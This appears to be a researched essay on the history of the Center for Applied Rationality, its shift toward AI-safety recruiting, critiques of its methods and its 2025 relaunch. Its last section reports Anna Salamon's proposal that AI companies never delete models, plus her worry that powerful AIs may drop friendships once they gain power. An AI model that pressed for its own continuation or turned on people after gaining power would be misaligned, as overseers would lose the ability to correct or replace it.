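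In double crux, a technique CFAR made popular, two people who disagree look for a crux, a further claim that both their views depend on. In Salamon's practice exercise, two players without internet access estimate how many barrels of oil the world sold in 1970. One might guess high and the other low because they disagree about how many people owned cars. They can then compare what they know about cars instead of defending their totals. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether AI will improve suddenly might find, as the 2010 paper proposed, that they really disagree about whether intelligence rests on simple principles.

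A trigger-action plan (TAP) is simpler: the person picks a specific event and decides beforehand what to do when it happens. For example, someone might turn the intention "I'll plan better" into the TAP "when I agree to a new project, I'll write down how long the last similar one took." This addresses the weakness Salamon described in 2010 because it ties a good intention to a cue in the surroundings, so the person does not have to rely on remembering it at the right moment.

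### From better thinking to lower AI risk

In *Why CFAR?* (2013), CFAR argued publicly that it would produce people able and willing to deal with whatever problems proved to matter most. Such people would need competence, accurate beliefs and a desire to do good. For this to reduce AI risk, a workshop has to improve how people think, this has to improve their judgement about AI, and some of them then have to do useful work on the problem.

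It is unclear whether a workshop can improve anyone's thinking. In 2016, a commenter told a story about Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who helped discover the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. Kahneman's team was writing a textbook on judgement and expected to finish in about two years. Then one member recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and took eight years. If experts on a mistake still make it, a few days of classes may not help much. Another commenter replied that knowing about the fallacy could make people less prone to it without making them immune. That is true, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

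Critics of CFAR's 2013 appeal also asked what its teachers had achieved. They argued that a self-help instructor, unlike a master craftsman, may have a record only of teaching a skill and not of using it. A defender answered that nobody could have a long record in a subject that CFAR was still inventing. When a reader asked Salamon in 2016 for real problems that CFAR's students had solved, she said that some were running start-ups or doing research, but that she knew of no notable discoveries yet.

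Better thinking then has to carry over to AI, where feedback is scarce. People can check a guess about oil sales in minutes, but may wait decades to learn whether they were right about an intelligence explosion. Salamon also expected clear thinkers to take the risk seriously. If she was wrong about the risk, successful training at CFAR would lead people away from AI safety work instead of getting more of them into it.

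Finally, people who take the risk seriously have to be able to help. Salamon argued in 2016 that too few people had enough rationality, competence and care, because anyone with plenty of all three would already be having a large effect. A reader replied that impact also takes luck and a talent for persuading people who aren't thinking rationally, and that careful reasoners may lack this talent. If so, the world may have more of these people than Salamon thought, and training more of them would achieve less. Another reader answered that luck is a reason to train more people, since some of them will be lucky. This is a good reply to the point about luck, but it doesn't address the need for persuasion.

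Salamon favoured students with a strong background in science and mathematics. She looked for people whom CFAR could most easily help to think well, and who would then be likely to affect the world. She also wanted politicians and civil servants to come, but thought they would be harder to teach. A commenter on *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* (2016) asked for evidence that CFAR's students were better placed to help the world than other people in rich countries with the same IQ. This is the right comparison, because talented people may do important work whether or not they attend a workshop.

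The method in the 2009 talk multiplies the chances of each step, so if each of the three steps had an even chance, the plan would work one time in eight. One commenter on the 2013 appeal argued that the indirect route could still beat giving directly, because money that turned two careless donors into effective ones could help twice as many people as the same money given to a charity. Another replied that GiveWell was already more than doubling its community every year, so CFAR had to beat a much higher standard than a single direct gift.

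### How the stated reasons changed

From 2012 to 2016, CFAR publicly presented itself as cause-neutral, meaning it taught people to think better without favouring any one problem for them to work on. Its 2013 appeal fits that description. By January 2015 the emphasis had shifted slightly. In *CFAR fundraiser far from filled; 4 days remaining*, a reply to a potential donor called thinking skill one of the biggest historical drivers of progress and said it might matter even more if humanity faced unusually tricky existential risks (risks that could kill everyone or permanently ruin the future).

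Salamon made the change public on 3 December 2016 in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. She wrote that CFAR cared a lot about AI safety and that work on it was being held back by collective epistemology, which is how well a group of people reasoning together arrives at true beliefs. She thought this limited the work more than the number of people who endorsed AI safety or acted on it did. CFAR would therefore try to improve how people in the relatively small groups working on existential risk thought, alone and together.

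This diagnosis differed from the one that had brought her into the field, when hardly anyone worked on the problem. It also changed what CFAR had to achieve. Under the new mission, a workshop could succeed without recruiting anyone if it helped people already working on AI risk notice their mistakes. The new audience also included AI researchers and graduate students, members of the effective altruism movement (who try to work out how to do the most good) and "rationality geeks".

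Salamon summed up the approach as "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", that is, making people's beliefs more accurate instead of spreading a message. The Brier score measures forecasts by the squared difference between the probability a person gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. One reader pointed out that lower scores are better, so nobody should want to boost them. The reader's more serious complaint was that the score barely distinguishes between some forecasts of rare events, which matters to people who study unlikely catastrophes. If something happens that one person had given a 1 percent chance and another a one-in-a-million chance, their scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, although the second forecast was far worse. A logarithmic score, −log p, where p is the probability given to what happened, separates the two clearly.

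Salamon was not satisfied with the wording of the mission. When Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, asked people to discuss the statement that CFAR had partly refocused on AI safety, Salamon wished for "a wrong question button". She described the aim as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but admitted that she did not yet know how to say this clearly. The phrase can make sense, although it sounds contradictory. A university, for example, may serve its country best by letting researchers follow the evidence, because research that has to support a policy is less useful to policymakers. But the two aims conflict when they call for different choices, such as whom to admit.

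Salamon's later recollections suggest that AI risk guided such choices from the start. She has said the first camps in 2012, which SIAI still legally ran, included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from its official programme, but it remained a large part of her own motivation. It led her to try to keep control of the organisation and influenced whom she admitted. She also wanted to teach Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities based on evidence, because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI.

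In her 2025 account, Salamon gives another reason for her work on CFAR from 2012 to 2020. She wanted to provide a community where people working on AI risk could feel less alienated from their surroundings. She and others had worked very hard while feeling cut off from almost everyone, because most people could not take in the danger. The 2013 appeal also described building a community, but as a network of capable people who would do good, and it did not mention loneliness.

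These reasons mostly fit together, since a group of friends can also be a good place to learn and to find colleagues. The public neutrality fits less well. Salamon wrote in December 2016 that she had "goofed this up", most notably with Smith and Galef, who had joined to create a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning rather than deliberate deception, and compared it to telling a friend that a project will be done by Tuesday and then not doing it. This is her own account of her motives, but she gave it when the events were recent and in a post where she was asking for trust, so admitting the mistake risked damaging that trust.

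### The dispute over cause neutrality

Salamon answered critics of the new mission on 12 December 2016 in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. She promised to give participants all the information they would want, even if CFAR's staff thought some of it misleading, and to introduce them to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint. She also said CFAR should avoid methods that would work less well if people knew about them. CFAR would not treat every cause equally, she wrote, because it was too small to do everything.

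A lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 camps replied that an official cause would distort CFAR's methods. Staff who believed that AI risk mattered most, and who worked and socialized mainly with people who agreed, would be tempted to discover and teach only reasoning that supported this belief. Even perfectly honest staff would learn only what one kind of thinker could teach them. The error would also be hard to notice, because nobody can easily tell whether AI risk has fallen, whereas people working on climate change can check the temperature and people working on nuclear proliferation can count warheads. The lawyer asked how many of the best experts would still be able to accuse CFAR of failure if it had trained them to see it as a source of wisdom. The lawyer supported special seminars for AI researchers but expected that teaching only them would make AI risk worse.

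Salamon's promises protect the people in the room from having evidence withheld, but they do not fully answer the lawyer, because staff can develop a biased set of methods without hiding anything. She gave a better answer in the comments on her first post. The general workshops would continue, with about as much development time as before, partly because a variety of people doing different things improves the art of rationality and "increases its integrity", and partly because CFAR still needed the income.

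The next worry was that the new mission would put newcomers off. Several people told Salamon that, because they cared about AI safety, they wanted CFAR to stay neutral so that it could reach people who were wary of the subject. One wary guest at that year's May workshop had been willing to come partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. The guest doubted much of MIRI's work on AI and was embarrassed to be associated with it. At least two other commenters said they would stop donating.

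Salamon's main response was to keep the general workshops open. Galef would also start Convergence, a small CFAR project that took no position on AI, to help people in technology and academia use double crux. The guest's comment is good evidence that openness had a drawback, but it also supports Salamon's case. If some people came because they thought CFAR was more separate from AI work than it was, then its neutral image failed her own test, because it worked less well once people knew what was behind it.

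Another commenter feared that newcomers would feel even more pressure to accept the community's view of AI risk instead of thinking it through for themselves. That would damage what Salamon wanted to improve, because people who agree out of politeness add nothing to a group's knowledge. The commenter suggested two organisations, one for general rationality and one for reasoning about AI. Salamon agreed that the framing mattered and deleted a line calling CFAR's aim "explicitly AI Safety". She found the idea of a separate organisation interesting, but guessed that there was not enough money or staff to run a good one. The commenter thought that any such shortage in 2016 would end within a few years.

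## CFAR's results and Salamon's second change of view

From 2012 to 2020 CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer, according to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (CFAR, 2025). *What's going on at CFAR?* gives total attendance as about 1,900, which counts some people more than once because they came to several programmes.

A large majority of donations in those years came from people worried about AI risk. Salamon writes that they gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, or because they expected it to help with AI risk in some other way. Much of the workshop income came from effective altruists, who were less put off by the $3,900 fee because they hoped a workshop would make them better at doing good. Some guests went on to work at MIRI, and some helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks.

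CFAR recruited most openly at AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a workshop series it ran from 2018 to 2020 partly to find staff for MIRI. In a comment on CFAR's 2025 announcement, a former AIRCS staff member described the workshops as part of an extended job interview, in which staff and guests assessed each other and guests picked up the culture of MIRI and the rationalist community. The AIRCS website stated the recruiting purpose, so these guests had clearer notice of it than people at the general workshops in CFAR's cause-neutral years.

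### Evidence that the workshops worked

In its early years CFAR said it was using randomised admissions to measure the effects of its training. This is the right design, because the applicants who lose a lottery for places show what would have happened without the workshop. A 2015 study by CFAR used a weaker design, comparing participants' answers before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Participants reported higher life satisfaction at the follow-up, among other improvements.

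People often sign up for a workshop when things are going badly, or when they have already decided to change their lives, and many of them would have improved anyway. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate that improvement from the effect of the workshop. Salamon acknowledged in 2025 that randomised trials had not verified most of what CFAR teaches.

A commenter on the 2025 announcement raised a similar problem with measuring success by income. People may do well because CFAR taught them something, or they may have been able to attend because they were already doing well. The commenter suggested that several rationality groups, and some similar groups that teach nothing, give their members the same test. They could, for example, ask people how sure they are that Japan has more than 100 million inhabitants, and check whether their confidence matches how often they are right. This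 would measure reasoning more directly, but the groups would have to test people before and after the training to see what it changed.

Former participants' accounts differ. One credited CFAR's workshops with a permanent increase in their sense of agency. Another said that a workshop ten years earlier had finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities, which they now think was a bad result. The workshops may have helped both people act on their goals, as CFAR intended. If Salamon is right about the danger of AI, that kind of help can also increase the danger.

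In CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question-and-answer session, Salamon said that a good number of AI safety scientists gave CFAR some credit for their ability to produce explicit knowledge. Ben Pace, who had attended several CFAR events, worried that CFAR published too little of what it learned for others to build on. Adam Scholl, a staff member, replied that CFAR aimed more to help create scientists than to do science. Pace found the answer helpful but not sufficient, because outsiders still could not check what CFAR had learned. CFAR's staff and alumni had explored practices such as chakras and the enneagram, a system of personality types. If they never turned their discoveries into explicit models, he argued, they would look much like other groups that had studied their own minds and lost touch with reality. Scholl's reply helps explain why CFAR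 published little, but outsiders can't judge from it whether the scientists became any better.

Some people wondered whether the workshops were just fun parties. In *CFAR's todo list re: our workshops* (CFAR 2025), Salamon answers with a habit that she and the former instructor Kenzi Ashkie noticed in alumni, sometimes years later. In her example, most people whose lawnmower breaks when the shops are closed decide they can't mow the lawn. Alumni may decide it isn't worth the trouble, but they usually know they could phone gardeners and try to rent a mower. This is a specific skill of the kind CFAR taught, though Salamon and Ashkie had taught the workshops themselves.

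CFAR's list also includes possible harms. CFAR's techniques seemed to help people with tasks that take five minutes or need a sudden insight. Some staff thought the techniques made it harder, or at least no easier, to exercise, learn slowly from textbooks and be happy in a steady job. Two commenters said they had used the techniques to exercise or had exercised more after a workshop.

Salamon knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after a workshop, among about 1,800 attendances. She also knew of one among accepted applicants who had not yet attended. She did not say how large that group was or how long its members had waited, so the two rates cannot be compared. She may also not have heard of every case. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come.

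### Salamon's post-mortem

Salamon wrote in *Comment reply* in June 2022 that CFAR had made less headway than one might have hoped in developing a real art of rationality, one that helps people make progress on difficult problems such as AI risk. She called her explanation "personal guesswork".

Her main explanation is how CFAR chose which classes to keep. Staff kept a class if they found it convincing, students liked it, and they approved of how it seemed to change the students. They paid too little attention to whether it helped anyone make long-term progress on a problem outside the workshop. Checking that takes a long time, and the answer may be unwelcome. Instructors who skipped the check could produce appealing classes faster, so their work tended to crowd out more careful work.

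Salamon had once hoped that the students' own goals would provide the missing test. But many people wanted to improve their careers or public speaking, where they could feel they were making progress by getting better at influencing others or themselves. Mathematics, programming and woodwork are better tests, because a proof or a table can fail no matter how persuasive its maker is.

AI safety was a poor test too, because it took far too long to learn whether a technique had helped. But CFAR could quickly see whether guests were moving into AI safety careers, admiring the staff or deferring to MIRI. Salamon had told herself to help people think and not to persuade them, but she believes these signals still influenced what she taught. Programmes for MIRI researchers did give some real feedback, and a class on Focusing, a technique for putting into words a vague sense that something is wrong,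 gained standing because it sometimes helped with concrete research.

Her clearest example is internal double crux, a technique she developed for settling a disagreement within oneself. In a 90-minute exercise on AI risk, guests held a conversation between what they believed in the abstract and what they actually expected to happen. The idea came partly from the way mathematicians keep studying a proof they already accept until they see why the theorem has to be true. Salamon featured the exercise prominently in AIRCS, largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously.

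Salamon now thinks that people often used the technique to override a correct feeling with a mistaken argument. A man she calls Bob had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with Salamon, he was no longer very worried about burnout and went back to the work. About a year later, he burned out badly again. One case cannot show that the technique caused the relapse, but Salamon said she had a number of similar stories. CFAR dropped the technique from its general workshops shortly before pausing them in 2020.

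At AIRCS Salamon also tried to make the workshop impressive. MIRI kept some of its research secret, so she wanted guests to judge its ability by the quality of thinking they saw. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet about views that might look foolish or that conflicted with MIRI's. Guests saw a selected sample of her thinking, which made it worse evidence of MIRI's ability.

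Mistakes of this kind are hard to correct in a group that tries to change how its members think, because members must use those same minds to notice that a change was bad. Salamon added that the danger grows once a group treats doubts about its cause as psychological problems that certain people can fix. Those people may also have power over the doubter's job or friendships.

Her account is persuasive because it does not require anyone to have acted in bad faith, but it is one person's reconstruction, and commenters offered others. One thought that CFAR had got "quite far", and that its surroundings in Berkeley explained part of what went wrong. Salamon agreed that CFAR had done real good, and listed useful techniques and the friendships people had formed. Another commenter suggested that the training might take ten years to produce results. In that case, a lack of results in 2022 would be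 weak evidence that CFAR had failed. But Salamon's point was that staff who have to wait ten years for results can't use them to choose next month's classes.

### What changed in 2020

Salamon dates the underlying change of mind to 2020, when she had what she calls something of an existential crisis. She worried that too much of her work at CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI was an attempt to get many people to share one view. In May 2022 she described a form of this as "narrative syncing", talk that aligns people on a shared story while looking like an exchange of information. For example, an instructor who tells a newcomer that serious people work on AI safety may mainly be telling them what to believe in order to belong, though the claim sounds factual. Evidence then matters less, because anyone who questions the claim seems to be rejecting the group.

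Salamon thinks fear and urgency made this worse, and she addressed part of that problem in her July 2022 post on responding to an "emergency". Someone who treats AI risk like a house fire, where it is right to ignore everything else for an hour, may go without rest, friends and curiosity for years, and will probably think less well as a result.

In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon applied this to her own behaviour. She had been afraid of AI all the time and had been backchaining, which means choosing actions by reasoning backwards from a distant goal. She therefore paid most attention to guests who might do AI safety work, donate or spread the community's culture. She was too tired to care much about guests who could make things or do research in ways that CFAR's staff could not. This undermined the purpose of the 2016 mission, because a group that wants more accurate beliefs needs to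 learn from people who know different things.

She also came to distrust large sacrifices for a distant reward. Many staff had worked more than sixty hours a week, and both staff and guests had made sacrifices because they expected the work to somehow help with AI risk. Her new rule is that CFAR should not depend on anyone making a large sacrifice unless that person has good reason to expect a benefit and can check whether it arrives. She compares this to chess, where people who lose by playing a friend's moves learn much less than if they had tested their own ideas.

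Her last objection was to the authority instructors had claimed. Guests who practise letting a teacher tell them what to do with their minds may later defer to someone worse, such as a cult leader. Salamon wrote that she was speaking from experience.

The new rule does not fit easily with the argument that brought her to AI risk. In 2009 she held that people get only one try at an intelligence explosion, so no one can learn from the final result in time. If everyone followed her rule strictly, they might neglect work on problems like this. But Salamon applies the rule only to what CFAR asks of people, and researchers can still check smaller steps, such as whether a proof is correct or an experiment can be repeated.

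### The dispute over how staff treated guests

When CFAR announced its return in September 2025, Duncan Sabien advised people not to go. He had worked there from 2015 to 2019, long directed the curriculum and written CFAR's handbook. He said he had directly observed that certain staff had other agendas, often unstated, and did not reliably put participants' interests first or even second. He did not expect this to improve, because he had seen some of these people fail in new ways after each attempt to fix the problem.

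Sabien thought more than 95 percent of participants had no such trouble. He argued that satisfied participants are weak evidence against his claim, because most people would be satisfied even if the staff consistently harmed a few. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the harm occurred. He gave no specific cases, saying he was being as specific as he could. One reader replied that without details nobody could judge the behaviour or answer the charge.

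Salamon denied that it described her own conduct or that of any other team member. She said that she had felt a duty of care, and had generally told participants about an agenda, such as AI safety recruiting, when it affected her dealings with them. She thought her mistake concerned narrative syncing and how she had set up the community, not what she owed to individuals. One commenter pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than people who don't.

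Salamon did admit, more narrowly, that she suspected a number of participants had suffered subtle damage to their skills or outlook that neither they nor the staff could easily track. She also admitted harming people by trying to talk with parts of their minds that were not ready for outside pressure. Most of these people were not guests at the general workshops, and many were desperate to help with AI safety.

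The former AIRCS staff member mostly supported Salamon but described a conflict. About a quarter of AIRCS was Circling, a practice in which people talk openly about how they feel in each other's company. Staff might spend days in deep personal conversation with a guest and then decide fairly quickly in a meeting that the guest was not good enough. The staff member sometimes found this callous, but thought the team had handled it well and knew of no case in which the team had exploited anyone.

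Salamon's post-mortem supports part of Sabien's charge. She had written that her wish to recruit influenced which techniques she taught and which opinions she shared. Guests who knew that AIRCS recruited for MIRI might not have known about this influence. Her account is evidence that an agenda affected the teaching, but not that staff knowingly sacrificed a guest's welfare to it.

### The relaunch

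CFAR returned in stages. *CFAR is running an experimental mini-workshop* (CFAR, 2025) announced a three-day trial in Berkeley for June 2025. CFAR then held full pilot workshops in California in November 2025 and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. It later announced another in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October 2026 (CFAR, 2026).

About two-thirds of the material is from the old workshops, including TAPs and double crux. Most of the rest concerns what *More details on CFAR's new workshops* (CFAR, 2025) calls "who-ness". Salamon admits that she has no technical definition of the term, but she uses it for things we tend to miss when we think of people as bundles of beliefs and goals, such as the energy people get when someone notices a detail they worked hard on. In Questing, a popular new exercise, one guest works on anything they like for about ten minutes while another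 helps as directed, and then they swap.

All the instructors now work very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them, and that they will find it easier to consider closing CFAR if it isn't their only source of income and meaning. She has also said that CFAR no longer chooses its work by working backwards from the goal of AI safety. It does not aim to recruit people to the field or to persuade them about AI policy.

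Salamon thinks the problem of doing something "to" guests is probably solved. In November she felt relaxed around them, and the instructor Jack Carroll said he liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling at war with them. He later called this an exaggeration, but said he no longer felt he had to sell anything. These are good signs about the atmosphere but weaker evidence about the training, because in 2022 Salamon had warned against judging classes by how much people liked them. CFAR still lists the workshops' mechanism of action as unsolved. A guest wrote in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* (2026) that there was surprisingly little information online about what happens at a workshop.

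The new approach is also harder to fund, because CFAR can no longer ask for money on the grounds that it supplies MIRI with staff. In December 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for roughly four months, and the November workshop had lost about $28,400. If the new approach can't support itself, Salamon plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old one. This will test whether enough people value the workshops without a promise that they will help with AI risk, but good sales wouldn't show that the workshops improve anyone's judgement.

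### Salamon's view of AI in 2026

Salamon wrote in the December 2025 fundraiser that her motives "do and don't relate to AI safety", and promised a separate post on this in about a day. That promise was still in the fundraiser's text in May 2026. Her views on AI itself are clearer in *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* (2026), an essay about her experiments with language models.

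In 2009 Salamon compared AIs to aliens, but she now reports a "surprisingly deep analogy" between people and today's language models. She had expected models to have strange emotions or trouble with human ethical ideas, and found almost no sign of either. Models did better work when she showed appreciation or explained why a task mattered, and they responded to CFAR's exercises much as people do. The trials were informal, and models trained on human writing may react as humans do for quite different reasons. One commenter warned that people readily see a person where there is none, and can easily lead a model towards the answers they hope for.

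Salamon concludes that AI companies should be fair, kind and honest to their models. She suggests that they promise never to delete a model and spend perhaps 5 percent of the profits it earns on things it chooses, as long as these seem safe. She sees a chance of more than about 10 percent that future godlike AIs will inherit some of the "traumas and friendships" of today's models, and a similar chance that today's models or their descendants will help write the code for such AIs.

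Salamon doesn't think friendship will be enough. A person can sincerely become a friend and then forget the friendship after gaining power, and she expects this to be more common among nonhuman minds. She still considers AI "objectively insanely dangerous" and would prefer a pause on training very large models.
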